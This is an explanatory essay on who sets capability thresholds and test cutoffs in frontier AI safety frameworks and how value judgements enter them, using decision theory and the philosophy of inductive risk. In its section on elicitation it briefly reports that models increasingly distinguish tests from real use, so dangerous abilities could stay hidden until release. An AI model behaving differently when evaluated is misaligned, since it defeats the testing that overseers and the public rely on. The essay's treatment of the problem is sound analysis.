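# Who should set the thresholds in AI capability tests, and how value judgements enter them

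## Thresholds, cutoffs and the decisions they trigger

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do great harm. Most test for the ability to assist with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and automate AI research. A capability threshold is a specified level of an ability at which the developer, or a regulator, requires more safeguards or a halt. A test cutoff is the score or other result on a particular test that counts as evidence that a model has reached or is near the threshold. Developers set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards in published policies called safety frameworks.

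A company that sets these thresholds low will delay or restrict some models that would have done no harm, while one that sets them high may release a model that does harm. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about how far the choice is a technical finding rather than a value judgement, meaning a judgement about what matters and how much. They also disagree about whether developers, governments, independent bodies or the public should make it.

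### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk or by other factors, and could choose the levels themselves.

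METR's first comparison of published frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. METR (2025) counted twelve in March 2025, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Companies have kept revising their frameworks since then, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five large developers with new or fuller ones.

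Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. In both cases the developer still chooses the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

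### From a harm to a response

Five steps lead from the worry that an AI model might help a novice make a biological weapon to a decision about a particular model: naming the harm, deciding how much risk to accept, describing a capability threshold in words, setting a test cutoff in numbers, and prescribing a response.

Defining the harm means specifying who attacks, whom they attack and how. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) choose a person with basic scientific training who uses a known agent against civilians. Any such choice leaves out other cases; a test built around this novice, for example, gives little information about a team of experts who want to design a new agent. Some companies write a separate, higher threshold for that case.

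The accepted risk is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Other industries state it as a number. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. As an illustration for AI, they say a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. In 2024 they found no sign that companies had set such limits, though a company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it states it as a number. California's law sets a scale of harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage) but no probability. Choosing a probability means weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

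The capability threshold restates the worry as a description of what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues collected the definitions below, which were in force in April 2026.

| Developer and level | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | The tools available in 2021 |
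| Anthropic, "CB-1" | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | No baseline in the definition |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out reference scenarios, with added expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

The definitions are worded similarly enough that Anterola and colleagues think a common minimum is feasible in principle. But Google DeepMind's definition depends on how much harm would follow, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do for a user, so a model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's.

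None of these definitions contains a number, so someone has to supply one. Suppose a developer gives a harmless laboratory exercise to two groups of novices, and 30 in 100 finish it with the model's help, compared with 20 in 100 without it. OpenAI's definition refers to "meaningful" assistance, which does not settle whether ten extra successes per 100 are enough. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should be convenient to measure, correspond to the threat, and let experts agree on whether a result exceeds them. The novice thresholds do badly on the last criterion. In April 2026 Anthropic itself wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1.

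The last step is the response, which Anthropic describes as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level, stricter safeguards follow, for instance against misuse and theft of the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model at the next level, Critical, needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet specified what the Critical safeguards would be.

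### Three kinds of threshold

Developers and regulators draw limits in three different quantities: computation, capability and risk.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations), a figure that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as a proxy. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Brookings. Computation is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is only an indirect measure of potential harm. More computation usually makes a model more capable in general, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular model can guide a novice through laboratory work. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick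 out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold stands nearer, since the novice needs the ability itself. It still leaves out how many people would try, whether they could get access to the model, and how well society is prepared. A risk threshold, the limit on probability and severity, takes in all of these. The calculation behind it is simple to write down. Anterola and colleagues use

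$$\text{expected harm} = N \times P \times H$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the casualties if it does. The analyst works this out once for a world with the model and once for a world without it; the difference is the risk that the model adds. An attempt has several stages, and all of them must succeed, so

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

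where each *p* is the chance of completing one stage after completing those before it.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a threshold. Suppose an attempt has two stages and a novice has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each, so 1 in 100 attempts succeeds. A model that raises the chance at the first stage to 5 in 10 raises overall success to 5 in 100. If the second stage were much harder, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, the same help would raise overall success to only 1 in 20,000. The model would get the same score on a test of biological knowledge in both cases.

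Nobody has good estimates for most of these quantities. Anterola and colleagues assign no numbers to *N* or *H* for biological attacks and conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical minimum. Koessler and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2024 and therefore advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The difficulty remains two years later, at least for biology.

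### What a test can establish

The comparison between two groups of novices measures uplift: how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. Such trials are slow and costly, so developers usually begin with cheaper tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a typical sequence in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A company may first compare the new model's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that it already considers safe. If the new model scores higher, the company can test whether it supplies a bottleneck skill, one that experts think a novice would fail without. If it does, the company can simulate a large part of the scenario, with and without the model.

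A model's measured uplift depends on which tools people are assumed to have without it. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frameworks compare a new model with AI systems that already exist. Each model then adds only a little uplift over the one before, but these small increases can add up to a level that everyone would have refused at the start. OpenAI guards against this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, though that baseline becomes less realistic each year.

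The result also depends on elicitation, which is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training or repeated tries. A model may refuse a question that it could answer, and a tester who counts the refusal as inability will underrate the model. METR found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Elicitation is getting harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

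It is easier to show that a model has a capability than to rule it out. If novices with the model do far better than novices without it in a well-run trial, the model has the capability. If they do no better, the model may lack the capability, or the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too few tools, or recruited too few people to detect a difference. Ruling out the capability requires an argument that these flaws in the test don't explain the result.

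A test can miss a danger by clearing a model that has the dangerous capability, or raise a false alarm by flagging a model that lacks it. Gekker and colleagues say that missed dangers lead to decisions that carry serious risk, while false alarms lead to needless limits on useful models and a loss of trust in the tests. To guard against missed dangers, developers can add a safety margin by setting the cutoff below the capability level they fear, so that the test still flags a model that could reach that level with slightly better prompting. A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also produces more false alarms.

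Recent decisions have depended on this difficulty of ruling out a capability. In May 2025 Anthropic declared, provisionally and as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CB-1. Later that year OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The same problem has arisen in cybersecurity, where OpenAI cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical as one reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

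### Four tasks

Before a company can announce that a model "did not reach the threshold", someone has to decide how much risk to accept, set the cutoff, run the test, and judge the result. Setting the cutoff includes wording the capability threshold and choosing the test result that stands for it. Judging the result means deciding whether, given its uncertainties, it met the cutoff and what should follow. Running the test belongs to risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Deciding how much risk to accept belongs to risk management, which determines what to do about the harm. Setting the cutoff and judging the result draw on both.

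In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the standard order in older industries. An organisation writes down its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then analyses the risk, compares it with the criteria, and reduces it until it is acceptable. A company that picks the limit after it has seen the result can fit the limit to the model it wants to release. Gekker and colleagues ask for cutoffs to be set in advance too, because a dispute during the design of a test does much less damage than a dispute over its result.

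AI developers do not always follow this order. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, named no tests in advance for its biological and chemical thresholds. It called for a compelling argument for each model that the risk had not risen significantly, which in effect sets the cutoff and judges the result at the same time. This approach has some merit, and Microsoft defends its own thresholds, which are also stated in words, as more flexible while the science is young. But it gives outsiders little to check, and the Future of Life Institute finds that frameworks are sometimes unclear about who has the authority to decide.

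The test and the threshold can also come from different organisations. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network, and the model completed the whole attack in six of ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, according to OpenAI's report. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and applied the safeguards that its framework requires at that level. Anterola and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview's higher score triggered no such step under Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

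## The argument that a cutoff cannot be purely technical

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to models that might not have crossed their biological thresholds, because testing could not rule out that they had. Each company had to decide how much doubt was too much, which it could not determine from a test result. The philosophical argument that a cutoff cannot be purely technical is the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm that the error would do. Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) set out the argument in a classic form, and Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended it to earlier stages of research.

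### From uncertain evidence to a value judgement

Many of Rudner's contemporaries held that values affect which questions scientists study but have no place in the methods they use to answer them. Rudner thought the usual objections to this view were weak. Scientists do choose their topics and do have biases, but that doesn't show that the method itself needs value judgements. His own argument has four steps:

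1. No amount of evidence completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
2. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question.

If all four hold, nobody can accept or reject a hypothesis without a value judgement. Rudner's examples come from industrial quality control. Someone checking whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence before passing it than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. This is true even if both use the same statistics on equally good samples.

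The argument's first step, which is hard to dispute, is that testing a hypothesis always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory (Douglas, 2009). AI tests leave this gap too, because evaluators cannot anticipate every scenario in which a model might do harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore concludes that evaluations cannot give total confidence in a model's safety.

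The later steps are more controversial. Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi both tried to limit the role of ethical values, Jeffrey by arguing that scientists need not consider what would follow from wrongly accepting a theory. Rudner had already considered the objection that scientists could report a probability and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, and needed a standard of evidence to do so. Not everyone finds this reply convincing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

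This objection applies less to test cutoffs than to science in general, because a cutoff is itself a rule for accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. An evaluator who reports only a probability leaves someone else to set the cutoff.

Disputes about the burden of proof are often about the third step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify intervention, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. An inconclusive result would let a model through under a rule that requires proof of danger, but not under one that requires proof of safety. Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing whether to risk letting a dangerous model through or holding back a safe one.

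### From the cost of errors to a cutoff

We can write the third step as a calculation. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has the dangerous capability. Let *F* be what people lose when a developer restricts a safe model (a false alarm), and let *M* be the extra harm when a developer releases a dangerous one (a missed danger). Correct decisions count as zero loss.

Restricting the model is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Releasing it is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *pM*. The developer should restrict the model when releasing it has the higher expected cost:

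$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a danger and restricting a safe model are equally bad, the developer should restrict any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If missing a danger is four times as bad, a 20 per cent probability of danger is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the general version, in which the decision-maker assigns a value to each of the two errors and the two correct decisions. The rule here needs only two numbers because it measures how much worse each error is than the correct decision in the same situation.

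Medical statisticians also work backwards from a threshold to the value judgement it implies. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If he waited for a 50 per cent risk, he would be treating the two as equally bad. By the same reasoning, a developer who restricts only models that are more likely than not to be dangerous is treating a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm.

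The rule gives no answer when one of the costs is missing. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains exercises on this point. In one, a language model has to decide whether to intervene with a student who may drop out, given the cost of failing to intervene but not the cost of intervening needlessly. The correct answer is to report a probability, point out the missing cost and make no decision.

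*F* and *M* depend on facts as well as values. For *M*, the factual questions include how many people would misuse a dangerous model and how many people they would kill. *M* also depends on how much weight those deaths should have against the benefits of release, which better forecasts would not settle.

### One set of scores, three cutoffs

An invented example shows how far the cutoff can move. Suppose that one in five models is dangerous, and that safe models average 50 on a developer's biology test while dangerous models average 70. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of models score within 10 points of their group's average.

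A score of 60 lies midway between the averages and is equally likely to come from either group. It therefore leaves the probability of danger where it started, at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Higher scores raise the odds and lower scores reduce them. For a score *x*,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{4}\,e^{(x-60)/5}$$

The decision rule tells the developer to restrict when these odds exceed *F*/*M*. Solving for *x* gives the best cutoff:

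$$x = 60 + 5\ln\frac{4F}{M}$$

| How bad a missed danger is | Restrict when *p* exceeds | Best cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Errors per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a false alarm | 50% | 67 | 38% | 5% | 76 missed, 36 false alarms |
| 4 times as bad | 20% | 60 | 16% | 16% | 32 missed, 127 false alarms |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 44 | 0.5% | 73% | 1 missed, 582 false alarms |

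The test, the scores and the share of dangerous models are the same in every row. Suppose a new model scores 62, which means there is a 27 per cent probability that it is dangerous. Three developers could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether to release the model, and reanalysing the data would not settle the disagreement. The developer who thinks the errors are equally bad would release it, and the other two would restrict it.

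Choosing the cutoff that gives the fewest mistakes also involves a value judgement, because it gives each missed danger the same weight as each false alarm, as in the first row. In this example that cutoff is 67, with 112 mistakes per 1,000 models, compared with 159 at a cutoff of 60 and 583 at 44.

The cutoff also depends on facts, such as how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 20 were dangerous, a developer who thought a missed danger four times as bad would set the cutoff at about 68, almost the same as the developer in the first row. An outsider who saw only the cutoff could not tell whether the developer thought that missed dangers were tolerable or that dangerous models were rare. To check the choice, the outsider needs to see the estimates and the valuation separately.

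A more precise test reduces the disagreement over the cutoff but does not remove it. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, the three best cutoffs would be about 62, 60 and 56. The strictest developer would then flag 12 per cent of safe models, compared with 73 per cent under the less precise test.

Real developers do not have curves like these, because they have few models to compare and no agreed list of which were dangerous. They often express their preference between the two errors through the size of their safety margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers set this margin as an amount of training computation or a number of months, to give themselves time to prepare safeguards. They then choose a test result that indicates the model is still that far from the threshold. Whether a margin of, for example, three months is enough depends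 on how they weigh the two errors.

### Judgements that come before the score

The invented example starts with the scores already known. Douglas argues that researchers take inductive risks well before that, when they choose a method and when they classify what they observe. Her main case is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. They fed rats different doses for two years and examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

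Other pathologists read the same slides again in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Douglas reports how many female rats each reading counted as having liver tumours:

| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
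| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All the counts came from one experiment and differed only in how the slides were classified, yet at the middle dose the highest count was three times the lowest. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading could not agree on the doubtful slides and settled them by majority vote.

A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while counting them all as cancer will make it look more dangerous. Douglas concludes that pathologists who can foresee these effects have to consider which error is worse. Hiding the dose from them would help, since their errors would then fall more evenly on treated and untreated rats. But it could not work fully here, because rats given the two higher doses had liver damage that was visible on the slides,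 and most of the borderline cases came from those rats.

The three counts do not prove that values caused the disagreement, since pathologists adopted new categories for rat liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s, which may explain part of the drop by 1990. But the disagreement continued under the new categories, and the choice had consequences, since Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Douglas makes a similar argument about interpretation, where scientists disagreed over whether dioxin has a safe dose.

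AI evaluators also face borderline cases. In an uplift trial, a grader may have to decide whether a novice who got all but one step right has succeeded. A strict grader will understate the danger if the missing step is easy to look up, and a lenient grader will overstate it if that step is the hardest part of the task. The grader makes this choice before anyone compares the total with a cutoff.

### What the test measures

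Even a test without errors would reflect a decision about what to measure. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) compares AI benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring models, with IQ tests. Designers of both cannot include every task, so they pick those they think matter. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages eight tasks into a single score for general language understanding. HELM, a later benchmark, adds tasks such as detecting toxic language and uses several measures of performance. Its designers openly present their selection as a choice about what is socially important.

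Designers also decide what a good score should predict. An IQ test might predict school results, health or success at work, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the choice depends on which outcomes people value. Popular benchmarks then influence later research. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve matching sequences of text, and Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li suggest that this may have favoured the kind of model that now dominates the field.

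This argument is about benchmarks in general, but it also applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, and not only to the choice of which attacker to study. If a developer averages a written exam with a laboratory exercise, the weights determine how much a good exam result can make up for failure in the laboratory. Someone has to make these decisions before a cutoff of 60 means anything.

Defenders of value-free science can accept much of this. Rudner noted their standard reply, that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. They can therefore admit that values shape the design of a benchmark more easily than they can admit that values shape a standard of evidence, and the first admission shows less about scientific method. But it matters just as much to whether a cutoff is purely technical, because the cutoff depends on the benchmark's design.

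Misreading a benchmark can do harm even when no decision follows directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If researchers wrongly infer that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may intervene less effectively than they could. The opposite mistake may lead governments to rely on algorithms that harm the people they were supposed to help.

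### Cutoffs that people apply by routine

Many people who apply a cutoff never weigh the possible errors against each other. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021) gives the example of a hospital technician who prepares blood results with standard devices and procedures. The technician may not know how the procedures balance one kind of error against another, so it would be odd to say that the results reflect the technician's values. This looks like a counterexample to Rudner.

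Magnus answers that the values can belong to someone else. A committee may have weighed the errors when it wrote the procedure, or an engineer when designing the device. The balance they chose persists after everyone has forgotten the reasons, which Magnus calls value inertia, a term borrowed from Per Wikman-Svahn. Sometimes a company adopts a procedure in haste and nobody weighs the errors, but the people who use the procedure still run the risks.

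The usual standard for statistical significance is a good example. Suppose the 30 successes with a model's help and the 20 without, from the earlier example, came from groups of 100 novices each. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Many researchers call a result significant only if that figure is below one in twenty, so an analyst who follows this convention would report no significant uplift.

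With groups of this size, the convention limits false alarms to about 5 per cent but misses a true rise from 20 to 30 per cent about 63 per cent of the time. That balance may suit a journal that wants to avoid publishing false discoveries, but it's hard to see why it would suit a search for models that help people make biological weapons. According to a statistics textbook of his day that Rudner quotes, there was "nothing sacred" about the customary levels, which had become established without any rigid theoretical justification.

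Magnus wants institutions to be able to revisit a practice when its use or the prevailing values change. Applying a significance level from academic research to the release of an AI model is clearly a change of use. He does not want scientists to reopen every convention. An institution that did so would get nothing done, and standard instruments are useful because people can rely on them without rethinking their design.

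### Limits of the argument

Values help to set the standard that evidence has to meet, but they are not evidence themselves. Douglas follows the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. She observes that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument, in science as elsewhere. In the worked example, *F* and *M* determine the cutoff but have no effect on *p*. A developer can justify restricting a model at a 5 per cent probability of danger because a missed danger would be terrible, but cannot justify lowering the estimate from 27 per cent to 5 because a release would be profitable.

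Magnus specifies that the relevant costs are those of believing something when it is true or false, not those of its being true or false. Having cancer is bad, but it is good for a patient who has cancer to believe they have it. Similarly, a company may be very sorry to learn that its new model is dangerous, but its regret is no reason to doubt the result.

The argument does not make cutoffs arbitrary, because once people agree on the probabilities and on how bad each kind of error is, anyone can calculate which cutoffs are better. A developer that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm would be mistaken to set the cutoff at 67 instead of 60, since its expected losses would be about a third higher by its own valuation. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also leave room for neutrality, arguing that once researchers have settled what to measure and by what standard, they should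 judge the results only by what helps to find the truth.

Values also matter less when the evidence is strong. In the example, a model that scored 95 would almost certainly be dangerous and one that scored 20 would almost certainly be safe, so all three developers would make the same decision about each. Douglas accepts that scientists can ignore the consequences of error when the chance of error is tiny, or when a mistake would affect nothing outside their own research. But mistakes in tests for dangerous AI capabilities would usually have effects outside the research, and the chance of error in the borderline results of 2025 was not tiny.

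Rudner wanted scientists to state the value judgements their work requires, because scientists who ignore these judgements still make them, but haphazardly. For a capability test, that would mean publishing the ratio of *M* to *F* along with the cutoff, though this would not settle whose ratio to use. Much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, through delayed releases and lost sales, while the harm from a missed danger would fall mostly on people outside the company.

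## The argument for keeping value judgements out of measurement

Some philosophers and risk analysts think that the people who test a model should not weigh *M* against *F*. They and their critics agree that how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, but disagree about how much value judgement remains in the measurement once someone else has made that decision. According to Dressel (2022), many specialists in science and values now reject the ideal of value-free science. Its defenders still have good arguments, some of which fit AI testing well.

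### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, as Rudner claimed, scientists should not accept hypotheses. He thought they should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample make it probable that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so the scientist couldn't suit both by either accepting or rejecting the batch. Applying the stricter standard to everyone doesn't help, because it would be the wrong standard for the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each make the right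 decision.

AI models have more than one use too. A developer might offer a model through a service that it monitors, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. The developer can shut down a service but cannot take back published weights. A 5 per cent probability that the model could help novices make a weapon might therefore be acceptable for the service and too high for the weights. An evaluator who reports only that the model is "below the threshold" has in effect decided whether the risk is acceptable in both cases.

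Reporting the plain probability also avoids applying caution twice. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 10 per cent probability that a model is dangerous but reports 25 per cent to be safe. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm restricts any model with a reported probability above 20 per cent, including this one. By the regulator's own values, the developer should have been free to release it.

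Rudner objected that reporting a probability is itself an acceptance. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain how a scientist settles on a number to report. Jeffrey admitted that the objection was weighty and that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal to it. He thought this would not save Rudner's view, because a single verdict on the vaccine still could not serve both the doctor and the vet.

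The fuller answer in MacGillivray's (2019) *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* is that evaluators can incorporate doubt about a probability into the probability itself. An evaluator who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent can report 20 per cent. The evaluator can also say how far the figure is likely to move as new data arrive, which might persuade a regulator to wait for another trial. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already reports its confidence alongside its estimates.

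Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to MacGillivray in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that any such figure is a further claim that could be wrong. An evaluator can consider more or fewer possible sources of error, and has to stop somewhere. They add that people often have no definite probabilities to report. This shows that every estimate depends on judgement, but a further argument is needed to show that the judgement is about values. That argument is easiest to defend when more checking would take little effort and a wrong figure could lead to deaths, since the evaluator can then hardly justify stopping without weighing that effort against the possible harm.

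### Scientific standards and hedged claims

Isaac Levi, another early critic of Rudner, agreed that scientists can accept hypotheses but distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. In his view, science has its own standards of evidence, and scientists who have committed themselves to those standards can apply them without relying on social values. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the evidence does not yet show that a model helps novices, and the company could still restrict the model because the danger is a serious possibility.

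Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, also defend value-free standards of evidence. As they read it, the argument from inductive risk claims that science's own standards cannot determine how much evidence is enough, and that social values may properly fill the gap. They reject both claims. They argue that although scientists can always be wrong, this does not make scientific standards arbitrary. A significance level, for instance, only helps researchers decide whether there is an effect in the data, and accepting a theory takes further checks by other methods. Uygun Tunç and Tunç expect scientists to agree about evidence eventually, because scientists share the aim of finding the truth. Disagreements about social values may never end, so they think using those values to set the standard would weaken scientific conclusions and might close debates too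 early.

But consensus takes time, and a company with a release date may have to act before researchers reach it. The argument is therefore more convincing about what researchers should eventually believe than about a test report due next month. It is still compatible with caution in the meantime, because Uygun Tunç and Tunç, like Levi, distinguish the evidence needed for a scientific conclusion from the evidence needed for a practical decision.

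Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, deals with the shortage of time differently, arguing that scientists who lack the evidence for a plain claim can make a weaker one that their evidence fully supports. They can say that an outcome is possible, that they have been unable to rule it out, or that it follows from certain assumptions. They can keep adding qualifications until the claim is as secure as the facts that policymakers take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic. In the extreme case, they can admit that they don't know.

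Betz uses the guidance for IPCC authors as his model. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution. As he reads it, authors who cannot agree on a range should try to give an order of magnitude instead. He wants this kind of advice on democratic grounds, because legitimate institutions should set a society's goals and, in his view, experts who mix their own values into their findings take over part of that task.

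Douglas anticipated this strategy. She argued that even a statement of uncertainty may be inaccurate, and that deciding the remaining doubt is unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz replies that the doubt left after enough hedging is like the doubt about whether the earth is a disk, which no policymaker needs to consider.

When AI companies announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help, they made a hedged claim of the kind Betz recommends. People who disagreed about how dangerous the models were could all accept it. The companies then made a value judgement when they treated this doubt as enough reason to add safeguards.

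But hedging makes a claim less informative. Hicks and colleagues think the central problem is that analysts have to balance the demands for reliable and useful claims. "This model might help a novice" is true of many capable models, so it would not help a regulator tell them apart. An evaluator who makes a more informative claim takes a greater risk of being wrong, and has to decide whether the extra information is worth that risk.

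### Estimating a quantity

Rudner and Jeffrey both discussed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a batch of vaccine contains active virus. MacGillivray thinks this misrepresents risk assessment. Regulators did once ask yes-or-no questions. The Delaney Clause in American food law, for example, counted any additive as unsafe if it caused cancer in people or animals. The rule became untenable as chemists found more carcinogens in food than anyone had expected, some far more potent than others. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and what each possible response would achieve.

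The earlier uplift trial shows the advantage of estimating. An analyst could replace the finding of no significant uplift with an estimate of 10 extra successes per 100 novices (30 with the model's help and 20 without it), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 fewer to 22 more. A regulator could then see that the data are compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the success rate. Both cautious and permissive regulators could use this estimate.

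The confidence interval accounts only for chance. MacGillivray warns that measurement errors and other biases are often more important, and that significance tests ignore them too. He recommends additional methods to address them, such as varying the assumptions, comparing several models and asking experts for probabilities in a structured way.

He would then put the estimates into a formal decision analysis, in which analysts list the available responses, work out what would probably follow from each, and rank them by openly stated values. An assessor cannot apply these values while measuring, because the harm an error does depends on the response. Overestimating the risk of a flood is likely to do more harm if the government resettles a town than if it improves the evacuation plan. An AI developer might cancel a release, restrict it to vetted users or add monitoring. Evaluators who tried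 to account for the harm of errors in their measurements would need a different estimate for each response.

MacGillivray also complains that philosophers in this debate tend to write as if false alarms harm only industry. Governments that spend money on needless precautions have less to spend on things that would benefit the public. An evaluator who biased every estimate towards danger could therefore do harm without noticing.

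He wants neutrality only in analysing and interpreting evidence. He says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that the whole of risk analysis could be free of values, since values determine which risks to study, which responses to consider and how to compare the outcomes. His distinction resembles the one that the 1983 Red Book, a report by the US National Research Council, drew between risk assessment and risk management.

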